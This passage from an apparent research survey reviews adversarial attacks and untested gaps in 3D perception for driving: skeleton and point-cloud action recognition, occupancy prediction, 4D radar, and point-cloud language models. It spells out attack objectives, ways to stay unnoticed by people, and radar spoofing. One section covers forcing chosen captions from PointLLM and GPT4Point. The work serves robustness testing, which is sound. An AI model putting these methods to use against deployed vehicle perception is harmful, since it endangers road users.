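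The usual small benchmark is MSR-Action3D, which has 567 depth-camera videos of 20 actions. Sun, Zhu and colleagues raised the accuracy on it to 97.21% in *Align then Adapt* (2026). Their method, PointATA, leaves the weights of a network trained on static 3D shapes unchanged and trains small added modules to handle time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | 8 frames | 16 frames | 24 frames | 36 frames |
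|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSTNet | 83.50 | 89.90 | 91.20 | Not given |
| P4Transformer | 83.17 | 89.56 | 90.94 | 82.81 |
| Mamba4D | Not given | Not given | 92.68 | 93.23 |
| PointATA, built on Point-MAE | 91.28 | 94.42 | 95.62 | 97.21 |

PointATA's scores at 36 frames are consistent with a test set of 287 videos, of which it would have misclassified eight. With so few videos, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 95% to 99%.

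### Attacks that keep the motion natural

People notice small errors in a moving skeleton. If a wrist jumps by 1 cm for a single frame at 30 frames a second, its acceleration changes by 18 m/s², nearly twice that of gravity, and the wrist visibly twitches. SMART, the 2021 attack by Wang and colleagues, therefore limits changes in acceleration and bone length as well as position. For an original motion *q* and an altered one *q̂*, it minimises

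$$L = 0.4\,L_{class} + 0.6\,\big(0.3\,L_{motion}+0.7\,L_{bone}\big), \qquad L_{motion}=0.6\,\|q-\hat q\|^2+0.4\,\|\ddot q-\ddot{\hat q}\|^2$$

where *L*_class falls as the classifier gets closer to an error, *L*_bone penalises changes in bone length and the two dots mark acceleration. With full access to five networks, SMART caused an error in 97 to 99% of attempts, averaged over the networks on each of three datasets. Forcing a randomly chosen wrong action succeeded in 72 to 90%.

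The attacks transferred unevenly between networks. Motions that SMART optimised against 2s-AGCN fooled three other networks about 98% of the time, but fooled a fourth, MSG3D, only 3%.

Wang and colleagues also recruited 41 people to judge the motions. Given the original label and the wrong one, they chose the original for 93% of the altered motions. When they saw an original and an altered motion side by side, they noticed no difference in 82% of trials. In a separate comparison on the motion-capture dataset HDM05, this share was 90% when the attacked network was ST-GCN but 42% when it was HRNN.

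*Bones of Contention* (Cao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents ISAAC-K, an attack that needs only the network's predicted label, not access to the network itself. It uses a different, openly available network to find the joints that matter most, then searches for a direction in which to move them. It keeps each bone within 10% of its original length and smooths the changes from frame to frame.

On NTU60's 3D skeletons, ISAAC-K fooled six graph-based networks at least 99% of the time, and successful attacks needed an average of 20 to 38 queries. It fooled two newer transformer networks 88 to 89% of the time. An earlier black-box attack, BASAR, succeeded in 60 to 97% of attempts on the same eight networks and usually needed several times as many queries. ISAAC-K could move 18 of the 25 joints, although Cao and colleagues call its changes sparse. Targeted attacks, which try to make the network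 output a particular wrong label, were much harder and succeeded only 19 to 31% of the time on 2D skeletons.

In Cao and colleagues' study with 80 participants, 92.5% chose the original label for the altered motions. In another task, participants saw an original and an altered motion together and chose which was real. Only 32% of answers were correct. People who saw no difference would be right about half the time, so this low score suggests that participants did see a difference and usually took the altered motion for the real one. The researchers instead take it as evidence that the attack is hard to notice.

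In *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) base their attack on a diffusion model that has learned what natural motion looks like. At each step, the attack compares the diffusion model's output for the original action with its output for a randomly chosen wrong action, and adjusts the motion slightly based on the comparison. The attack needs only the classifier's decisions, not its gradients.

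| Attack | Access | Success (%) | People who still chose the original action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART (2021) | Gradients | HDM05: 98.8; MHAD: 96.7; NTU60: 97.9 | 93.3 |
| ISAAC-K (2025) | Predicted label | NTU60: 88–100; NTU120: 83–100; NW-UCLA: 91–100 | 92.5 |
| Diffusion attack (2026) | Predicted label | 100STYLE: 100; HDM05: 99.8; NTU60: 100 | Not tested |

The 2026 attack was tested against classifiers that use randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input. Against the same defence, SMART had an average success rate of only 34% on 100STYLE, a motion-capture dataset of 100 movement styles. Part of the gap between the two attacks comes from an unfair comparison, because SMART did not average its gradients over the random noise. When Chang and colleagues added this averaging, SMART's success rate against one classifier rose from 43% to 81%.

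The diffusion attack pulls a motion towards another class, so the motion may actually become an example of that class, in which case the classifier's new label is correct. In a test across four networks, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time without using the target classifier, as we would expect if many motions had really changed class. When Chang and colleagues asked volunteers which motions looked altered, the volunteers picked this attack's motions least often. But the researchers did not ask what action or style each motion showed, so some of the attack's successes may not be classifier errors.

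### A defence from October 2026

In *QCLR*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tried to make skeleton networks robust with a module that rounds every input coordinate to the nearest 0.1 and replaces some of the network's internal features with the closest entries from a fixed list. They added it to three networks that learn mostly from unlabelled motions, and tested each on three datasets. The module lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points and sometimes raised it.

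| Attack | Largest shift | Success without defence (%) | Success with QCLR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 99.6–100 | 1.3–12.9 |
| SMART | Not given | 99.7–100 | 0.8–8.4 |
| APGD-DLR | 0.005 | 88.5–100 | 30.9–66.5 |

APGD-DLR, a refined version of PGD, succeeded far more often against the defence, even with half of PGD's limit and a third of its steps. PGD's low success rates are therefore mostly due to its poor search. Chen and colleagues argue that QCLR does more than hide useful gradients, but their tests on NTU60 support this only for input rounding. When only the internal features were rounded, PGD succeeded in 1 to 10% of cases and APGD-DLR in 97 to 100%.

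Rounding the input does protect against very small changes. A shift of 0.005 can alter a rounded coordinate only if the coordinate lies within 0.005 of a rounding boundary, which is true of about 10% of coordinates if they are evenly spread. At a limit of 0.05, an attacker could alter all of them. BASAR, which keeps going until it succeeds, still fooled every protected network, but it had to move the joints about two to four times as far.

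### What searches for attacks on point-cloud video found

An arXiv search using the names P4Transformer and PSTNet found no attack on point-cloud video. Another search covered millimetre-wave radar, which can also produce point clouds of people. Neither search included Mamba4D, gesture recognition or gait recognition, so the searches could have missed an attack published under one of those headings.

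*Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (2021) examines attacks on radar-based activity recognition, and *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) cites a universal targeted attack on the same task. Radar networks often take images of distance or speed as input instead of points, so radar point clouds can be called untested only after checking what input these attacks changed. *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (2026) studies a different threat, in which an attacker corrupts the training labels.

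The closest test on sequences of points uses event cameras, which record a pixel's position and the time whenever its brightness changes. In *Spatio-Temporal Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event Streams*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat each event as a point (*x*, *y*, *t*) and attack networks that read these points directly, including PointNet++. They report 100% success with full access to the network. This makes a successful attack on point-cloud video plausible, but the events have no depth, and the attack changes them only in the data file.

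*Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (Zalameda, Witherow and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks on 13-joint skeletons extracted from LiDAR videos of nine people walking. Before any attack, the network identified the walker correctly only 67% of the time. Training on generated adversarial skeletons raised this to 71% and lowered PGD's success rate by eight percentage points. The attacks altered the joints after extraction, so the results don't show whether altered LiDAR points would have produced the same joints.

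### Why the skeleton results don't carry over

Joints keep their identity from frame to frame, and the skeleton attacks depend on this. ISAAC-K, for example, smooths its changes by mixing the shifts in frame *k* with those in the frame before:

$$\delta'_k=\lambda\,\delta_{k-1}+(1-\lambda)\,\delta_k, \qquad \lambda=e^{-10c}$$

Here *c* is 1 if the two sets of shifts point the same way and 0 if they point opposite ways, so a sudden reversal is replaced by the previous frame's shifts. The formula works because each entry, such as the seventh, is the same joint in every frame. In a point-cloud video, the seventh point may lie on an elbow in one frame and on a knee in the next, so averaging their shifts would be meaningless. SMART's limits on acceleration and bone length have the same problem. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Paving the Way for Point Cloud Video Representation Learning*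 that points appear inconsistently across frames, which also makes it hard to track them or estimate their motion.

The attacker's access also differs. Cao and colleagues assume an attacker who intercepts the skeleton on its way to a cloud server. An attacker who can affect only the sensor must change the points instead, and the software that extracts the joints from those points may remove the change or amplify it.

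One skeleton attack could carry over to point-cloud networks, because it changes the body's pose, and a person could adopt such a pose in front of any sensor. Cao and colleagues replaced the legs in recorded motions with those of someone sitting, crouching or kneeling, while the upper body continued its action. Without any queries, this fooled six networks 5% to 37% of the time on NTU120, a larger version of NTU60. Recording people who drink or wave while kneeling would be an easy first test of a point-cloud network.

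### The missing test

A digital attack on point-cloud video could start with P4Transformer and PSTNet, which many later papers use for comparison. PointATA should be next, because it is more accurate and its first stage uses the same kind of convolution as P4Transformer, so an attack built on one may well transfer to the other. Testing Mamba4D would show whether the result depends on attention.

MSR-Action3D allows comparison with published accuracy, but NTU60 is large enough for more precise results. *MiliPoint* (Cui, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) provides radar point clouds of human activity and results for PointNet++ and DGCNN. Using its data would extend the test to a noisier sensor.

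The attack needs a limit within each frame and another between frames. If δ_{t,i} is the shift of point *i* in frame *t*, and *n*(*i*) is the nearest point in the frame before, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\ L\big(f(P_1+\delta_1,\dots,P_T+\delta_T),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta_{t,i}\|\le\epsilon,\quad \|\delta_{t,i}-\delta_{t-1,n(i)}\|\le\eta$$

Suppose ε is 2 cm and η is 0.5 cm. Without η, the surface of an arm could jump from 2 cm on one side of its true position to 2 cm on the other, a visible flicker of 4 cm. With η, a shift takes at least four frames to grow from zero to 2 cm. Matching nearest points between frames works poorly for fast movements, since a hand moving at 3 m/s travels 10 cm between frames at 30 frames a second. Estimated scene flow could provide better matches for these movements.

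The test also needs two random controls. One moves every point independently by up to ε, and the other uses random shifts that also obey the smoothness limit η. Independent shifts partly cancel out within a local area, while smooth shifts can bend a whole arm, so an attack that beats only the first control may succeed because its shifts are smooth. Running the unaltered video several times with different samples of 2,048 points would show how much the prediction varies without an attack.

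The tester should attack the averaged prediction for the whole video, count each video once, and leave out videos the network already misclassifies. People should then watch the altered point clouds and name the action, as they did for SMART's skeletons.

### Indoor actors and pedestrians on a road

Even a well-run test on these datasets would provide little evidence about recognizing pedestrians' actions in traffic. The depth cameras recorded people at close range, one short action at a time, with labels such as "drink water" and "high throw". A driving system must recognize whether somebody is about to step off the kerb or is waving the car through. It also has to detect and track the pedestrian before it can classify the action, usually from a moving vehicle.

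The point clouds are much sparser on a road. At 20 metres, a 64-beam LiDAR might measure a point every 5 cm horizontally and every 14 cm vertically. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide would return about 120 points, while P4Transformer takes 2,048 as input. An attack that moves points by 2 cm would be within the sensor's error, but hiding or adding 20 points could change the outline of an arm.

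A car also has little time to recognise an action. At ten scans a second, the 36 frames used for the 97.21% result take 3.6 seconds to collect, and a pedestrian can walk five metres in that time. Eight frames take only 0.8 seconds, but they reduce accuracy to about 91% for PointATA and 83% for P4Transformer. A tester could thin the indoor recordings to 120 points and ten frames a second, then measure clean accuracy before attacking the network. If the network can no longer tell the actions apart, the attack should wait for a network trained on LiDAR scans of pedestrians.

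## Finding the tasks that have not been tested

The apparent lack of attacks on point-cloud video rests on a handful of searches, and one paper filed under "gesture recognition" could overturn it. Anyone who reports such a gap should therefore state which names they searched for, where and when. Eight other tasks that a vehicle may depend on need the same treatment. The following procedure works for any of them:

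1. Write down what the model takes in and what it outputs, then collect all the names that researchers use for the task.
2. Search for each name together with terms such as "adversarial attack", "spoofing" and "physical attack". Repeat with the names of the most widely used models.
3. Follow citations backwards and forwards from the closest hits and from recent reviews.
4. Open every hit and record the task, the type of model, the kind of change, the attacker's knowledge, the data, and whether the test was digital, physical or closed-loop.
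5. Record the date and number of searches, including those that found nothing.

Following citations turns up papers that keyword searches miss. The 2026 *SoK* cites three attacks on automotive radar, and the 2025 *SoK* cites an attack on trajectory prediction that alters several frames. Lao and colleagues cite a 2022 attack on scan matching that predates *SLAMSpoof* by three years.

The overlap between the keyword and citation searches also gives a rough estimate of how many tests both have missed. Suppose the keyword search finds 12 tests, the citation search finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, and the two searches together have found 14, so about one is missing. The real total is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the same well-known papers. If neither search finds anything, the total can't be estimated this way.

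The details in step 4 matter because "tested" can mean very little. Researchers have attacked semantic segmentation on a real road, for example, but only with PointNet, a network from 2016. A good record leads to one or more of these labels:

- "No test found" means that searches under several names turned up nothing.
- "Natural corruptions only" means that somebody has measured the effect of rain, noise or missing sensors, but not of an attacker.
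- "Digital changes only" means that the attacks altered data files, and nobody has produced the same changes through a sensor.
- "Older models only" means that current models differ from the tested ones in ways that could change the result.

Scene flow gets the last two labels because all the attacks found are digital and none targets the newest models. Object detection has tests of every kind. In *MirrorGuard*'s closed-loop drives, for instance, a vehicle without the defence stops for a phantom obstacle. A task should be listed as "not searched" rather than "untested" if nobody has looked for tests of it.

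### Misleading names and claims of novelty

Some studies use "adversarial" to describe difficult sensing conditions rather than attacks. *Robust 4D Millimeter-Wave Radar Perception in Adversarial Environments* is a thesis about dust and stray reflections. *Reproducing and Extending RaDelft 4D Radar with Camera-Assisted Labels* (2025) uses "adversarial weather robustness" to describe a test with simulated fog.

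The word "occupancy" causes a different problem, because it also appears in papers whose attacks do not target occupancy prediction for driving scenes. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Based Cargo Occupancy Estimation via Differentiable 3D Simulation* (2025) attacks a network that judges how full a lorry trailer is. In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026), vehicles exchange occupancy maps as part of a defence, but the attack targets their shared object detection.

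Claims to be first need checking too. FlowCraft calls the robustness of scene flow unexplored, but it cites an earlier attack on scene flow. Chandorkar and colleagues described recent detectors as untested a month after ATLAS tested several. They may well not have known about those tests, but repeating the claim now would be an error.

Surveys can also leave out whole tasks. Guesmi and Shafique analyse 19 physical attacks on "LiDAR perception systems", but their taxonomy covers only object detection. A task may be missing from such a survey because it was outside the survey's scope.

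### 3D occupancy prediction

An occupancy network divides the space around a vehicle into voxels and predicts whether each one is empty and, if not, what fills it. This lets it mark an obstacle that a detector has no class for. In *UniOcc*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguish this task from occupancy forecasting, which predicts future grids from past ones.

Seven searches on 6 December 2026 found no attack aimed at a stand-alone occupancy network. The closest test is by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*. They attacked UniAD, which plans a path from camera images and contains an occupancy module, and VAD, which has no such separate modules. They had full access to both networks and altered the nuScenes input images. As a defence, they retrained both networks with adversarial noise at several internal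 stages. The table gives the average error of the planned path over the next three seconds, in metres.

| Attack | UniAD | UniAD, retrained | VAD | VAD, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| PGD | 2.43 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack, a set of attacks | 2.55 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.24 |

UniAD's error more than doubled under three quite different attacks. The results for VAD are harder to trust, because the retrained version planned better under PGD than with no attack. The size of the pixel changes is also unclear. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.2, which would be easy to see if the values run from 0 to 1.

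A stronger attack also altered the data passed between the modules. Retraining reduced UniAD's error under this attack by 3.49 metres, or 58%, which implies an error of about six metres before retraining. But an attacker who can alter that data could probably change the steering command directly.

Zhang and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests in CARLA, adding one fixed noise pattern to every camera image. VAD's driving score fell from 37.7 to 25.6 and UniAD's from 39.4 to 37.9. VAD's success rate in emergency braking fell from 14.5% to zero, but its low success rate without an attack makes it a poor subject for this test.

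These figures do not show whether the occupancy module failed, because the altered images also reach UniAD's tracking and mapping modules. The scores for the other tasks are in the paper's supplement, which is the first place to look. Even those scores would not show whether predictions of 3D occupancy grids are robust, because UniAD predicts occupancy on a flat, top-down map.

### What the corruption tests suggest about an attack

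The evidence on occupancy is much better for natural corruptions. In *OccStress*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied 21 kinds of corruption to data from nuScenes, Waymo and CARLA. On nuScenes, the mean IoU of the camera-only network ALOcc fell from 44.0 to an average of 27.7 when the images were degraded, and to 9.6 in simulated snow. The mean IoU of SDGOcc, which combines cameras and LiDAR, fell from 51.6 to 42.6 with degraded point clouds and to 35.4 with degraded images. SDGOcc seems to depend more on its cameras, so an attack on it should include the images.

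Zheng and colleagues also tested five forecasting networks by corrupting one past grid at a time. Corrupting the newest grid lowered the score by 17 to 23%, while corrupting the oldest grid that all the networks use lowered it by about 1% or less. An attacker may therefore need to alter only the latest frame. Detectors with a memory behaved similarly in ATLAS.

The forecasters' accuracy also depends heavily on the quality of their input grids. GenieDrive, the most accurate of the five, scored 42.6 with perfect grids but 17.8 with grids predicted from clean camera images. An attack test that starts from perfect grids would leave out most of the error that a vehicle faces even without an attack.

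Other recent work deals with further problems that involve no attacker:

- *Can we Trust Unreliable Voxels?* (2026) studies wrong training labels.
- *M²-Occ* (2026) studies missing camera views.
- *VoxSAOR* (2026) studies hidden objects and ambiguous depth.
- *Semantic Causality-Aware Vision-Based 3D Occupancy Prediction* (2025) adds random noise to the camera parameters, which cost ALOcc 21.9% of its score, or 3.3% with the proposed method.

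As in semantic segmentation, mean IoU would be a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is. *M²-Occ* uses a grid of 200 × 200 × 16 voxels, each half a metre wide, that extends 50 metres in each direction. If the voxels are also half a metre high, a car 4 metres long, 2 wide and 1.5 high fills 96 of the 640,000 voxels. Erasing one of ten such cars would lower the IoU for cars by about ten points, but the mean over 16 classes by only about 0.6. A tester should also count the voxels in the vehicle's planned path that change from occupied to free, or from free to occupied.

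### Scene completion

Scene completion fills in the surfaces a sensor can't see, such as the far side of a parked van. *Can we Trust Unreliable Voxels?* treats "semantic scene completion" as another name for occupancy prediction, so testers need to search for both terms. For this task, the December searches used only the term "semantic occupancy".

*A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) lists PointCA, an attack on networks that complete point clouds. A tester would have to check what data PointCA used and which later papers cite it before calling the completion of street scenes untested.

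*Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) attacks a related kind of network, which reconstructs 3D geometry from several photographs. The attack stayed about as strong as the number of photographs grew. This suggests that camera-based completion may also be vulnerable, but it doesn't show how false LiDAR points would affect completion.

### Two tasks that still need a search

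Panoptic segmentation is semantic segmentation that also separates individual objects, so that two pedestrians walking side by side don't merge into one. Road-surface estimation estimates where the ground is, how it slopes and where a vehicle can drive. We have not searched for adversarial tests of either task, so we don't know whether any exist.

For panoptic segmentation, useful search terms include "instance segmentation" and "4D panoptic segmentation", which also follows objects over time. Work on the road surface appears under "ground segmentation", "drivable area", "free space" and "traversability". One reason to start with the road is that it was among the classes most vulnerable to moved points in existing segmentation tests.

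### Place recognition and depth completion

Place recognition compares a new scan with stored ones to decide whether the vehicle has been in the same place before. SLAM uses it to correct accumulated errors. One arXiv search found no attack on this task. Other search terms to try are "loop closure" and "global localization".

Lao and colleagues came closest to testing place recognition when they hid landmarks from networks that align two scans. Those networks are given scans that belong together, whereas place recognition has to find the matching scan. A wrong match could do more damage than a missed one. If a SLAM system treats two similar junctions 80 metres apart as the same place, it may distort the whole map to join them.

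Depth completion turns a sparse point cloud into a dense depth map, in which every pixel has a distance. *Sparse and noisy LiDAR completion with RGB guidance and uncertainty* (2019) lists detection, tracking, segmentation and SLAM among the tasks that can use these maps. One arXiv search found no attack on depth completion.

Some of these networks try to handle ordinary sensor noise. The network in *Depth Completion from Sparse LiDAR Data with Depth-Normal Constraints* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) predicts how reliable each LiDAR measurement is and gives doubtful ones less weight. An attacker could look for false points that receive high reliability scores, and each one might distort the depth of many surrounding pixels.

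Many depth completion networks also use a camera image, which an attacker can target. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) uses an adversarial texture over a whole vehicle to mislead networks that estimate depth from one camera. A tester could try the same texture on a completion network, with and without LiDAR points on the vehicle, to see how much protection the points give.

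### 4D radar

A 4D radar measures distance, horizontal angle, vertical angle and how fast a surface is moving towards or away from it. It works better than LiDAR in fog but returns far fewer points. The radar scans in *RaLiFlow* (Fu, Xiang and Zhao, 2026) had about 500 points each, compared with 9,000 in the LiDAR scans. Sixty false points would be 12% of such a radar scan but less than 1% of the LiDAR scan.

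Five searches found no attack on a 3D detector that reads 4D radar. Attacks on automotive radar in general are common, and *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) divides them into jamming and spoofing.

Several of these attacks are physical. *TileMask* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) fooled radar detection networks with cheap objects that are easy to conceal. *MadRadar* (2024) can add, remove or move detections without needing the radar's settings in advance, and its evaluation includes real-world case studies. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used two small objects to keep a car hidden from a test vehicle's camera, LiDAR and radar.

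Two other tests are digital. Xiao, Zhou and Yan, in *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving*, simulated false objects at chosen positions, with an average error of 0.45 metres in distance and 2.67° in angle. At 20 metres, that angular error shifts the object by about 0.9 metres, usually too little to move it out of the intended lane. Hadad, Stainvas and Bilik (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers*, altered recorded radar point clouds and badly degraded a PointNet-based classifier. This is the closest to the missing test, but a classifier doesn't have to find the object first, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a detector.

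The tests we found on 4D radar itself use real weather. For example, *RAF* (2026) uses 58 recorded drives to test a detector that combines camera, LiDAR and 4D radar. In 9 of the drives, snow, rain or fog covers the entire camera image.

An attack on 4D radar has to keep the measured speeds consistent with the motion. For a point at position *p* that moves with velocity *v* relative to the sensor, the radar should measure

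$$v_r=\frac{p\cdot v}{\|p\|}$$

If an attack moves a phantom half a metre closer in each scan, at ten scans a second, the radar should measure an approach speed of 5 m/s for its points. When Fu and colleagues label moving radar points outside the marked boxes, they accept a point only if its measured speed differs by less than 1 m/s from the speed implied by its change in position. A tester could use the same limit to reject attacks that a simple consistency check would catch.

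### Language models that answer questions about 3D scenes

Some language models take a point cloud and a question as input and answer in words. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models*, Liu and Cheung (2026) attacked two of them, PointLLM and GPT4Point, by moving points, with full access to each model. They tested the attacks on ModelNet40 and Objaverse, a large collection of 3D objects.

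Their "vision attack" changes the model's internal description *f* of the object until it no longer resembles the original:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{f(x)\cdot f(x+\delta)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(x+\delta)\|}+\lambda L_{dis}(x,x+\delta)$$

where *L*_dis penalises visible distortion. The "caption attack" instead makes the correct caption less likely. Both also have targeted versions, which push the model towards the caption of a randomly chosen object from another category.

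GPT-4 scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many attributes of the correct caption, or of the attacker's caption, appeared in it. The table also gives the largest distance from a point in either cloud to its nearest neighbour in the other.

| Model | Attack | Match with correct caption | Largest distance | Match with attacker's caption | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointLLM | None | 46.6 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
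| PointLLM | Vision | 26.4 | 0.08 | 7.1 | 0.16 |
| PointLLM | Caption | 31.8 | 0.15 | 9.6 | 0.36 |
| GPT4Point | None | 48.4 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 |
| GPT4Point | Vision | 9.9 | 0.06 | 17.5 | 0.13 |
| GPT4Point | Caption | 11.2 | 0.09 | 27.7 | 0.22 |

It was easy to make the models give a wrong answer but much harder to make them give a chosen one, even with larger changes. If the objects are scaled to a radius of one, as is usual, a distance of 0.22 corresponds to about 44 cm on a four-metre car.

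Liu and Cheung conclude that these models are better than image-based models at resisting attempts to force harmful outputs. The table is weak evidence for that, because a caption for the wrong object isn't harmful text.

Both models describe single objects, and a further search found no attack on a model that answers questions about whole 3D scenes. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues designed physical patches to attack driving systems built on language models that process images. It is unknown whether such a patch would affect a model that processes point clouds.

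### Which gaps matter most to a planner

Occupancy prediction is the most serious gap, because a planner can treat empty voxels as drivable space. A phantom object from a detector usually has to get past a tracker before the vehicle reacts, but an error in the occupancy grid may reach the planner directly. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists explicit reasoning about free space as a strength of occupancy models. According to *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), OccWorld generates the future grid and the vehicle's path together. One altered input could therefore corrupt both.

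Road-surface estimation is the next task to search for, because the planner relies on it all the time. Many systems also remove ground points before they detect objects. If an attack raised the estimated ground height by 20 cm, such a system could delete a low obstacle along with the road.

Attacks on 4D radar matter most in fog or heavy snow, when the camera and LiDAR may not be able to rule out a false radar object. Errors in place recognition can be large, but satellite positioning or wheel sensors may reveal a sudden jump in the estimated position.

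Depth completion affects the planner mainly through the detector or SLAM system that uses its output, so a test should measure the error in that system's output. Panoptic segmentation overlaps with semantic segmentation and tracking, whose tests already cover part of the risk. A wrong answer from a language model is a nuisance if the model only describes the scene to a passenger, but if its output determines when the car overtakes, the model is part of the planner and needs closed-loop tests.

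The table lists the strongest kind of test found for each task.

| Task | Strongest test found | Main gap | Date of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying single objects | Digital, with and without access to the model | Objects are not street scenes | December 2026 |
| Object detection | Physical, and closed-loop | Few closed-loop tests | December 2026 |
| Semantic segmentation | Physical, with cardboard beside a parked car | Physical test on an older model only | December 2026 |
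| Scene flow | Digital, full access | Digital changes and older models only | December 2026 |
| Single-object tracking | Digital, including transfer between trackers | Digital changes only | December 2026 |
| Multi-object tracking | Digital, through the detector's input | Digital changes only | December 2026 |
| Trajectory prediction | Physical, with recordings processed afterwards | The vehicle never reacted | December 2026 |
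| Braking and cruise control | Closed-loop simulation with errors added to the detector's output | No altered point clouds | December 2026 |
| Localization and mapping | Physical, on moving vehicles | Mostly small vehicles | December 2026 |
| Action recognition from skeletons | Digital, with and without access to the model | Joints altered after extraction | December 2026 |
| Action recognition from point-cloud video | None | No test found | December 2026 |
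| 3D occupancy prediction | Indirect, through camera images given to UniAD | Direct tests cover natural corruptions only | 6 December 2026 (seven searches) |
| Scene completion | PointCA, on point-cloud completion | Street scenes need their own search | 6 December 2026 (as "semantic occupancy" only) |
| Panoptic segmentation | Unknown | Not searched | Not searched |
| Place recognition | None | No test found | 6 December 2026 (one search) |
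| Depth completion | None | No test found | 6 December 2026 (one search) |
| Road-surface estimation | Unknown | Not searched | Not searched |
| 4D radar detection | None; physical attacks on other automotive radar | Natural corruptions only | 6 December 2026 (five searches) |
| Language models for 3D scenes | Digital, full access, on single objects | No test found on whole scenes | 6 December 2026 |
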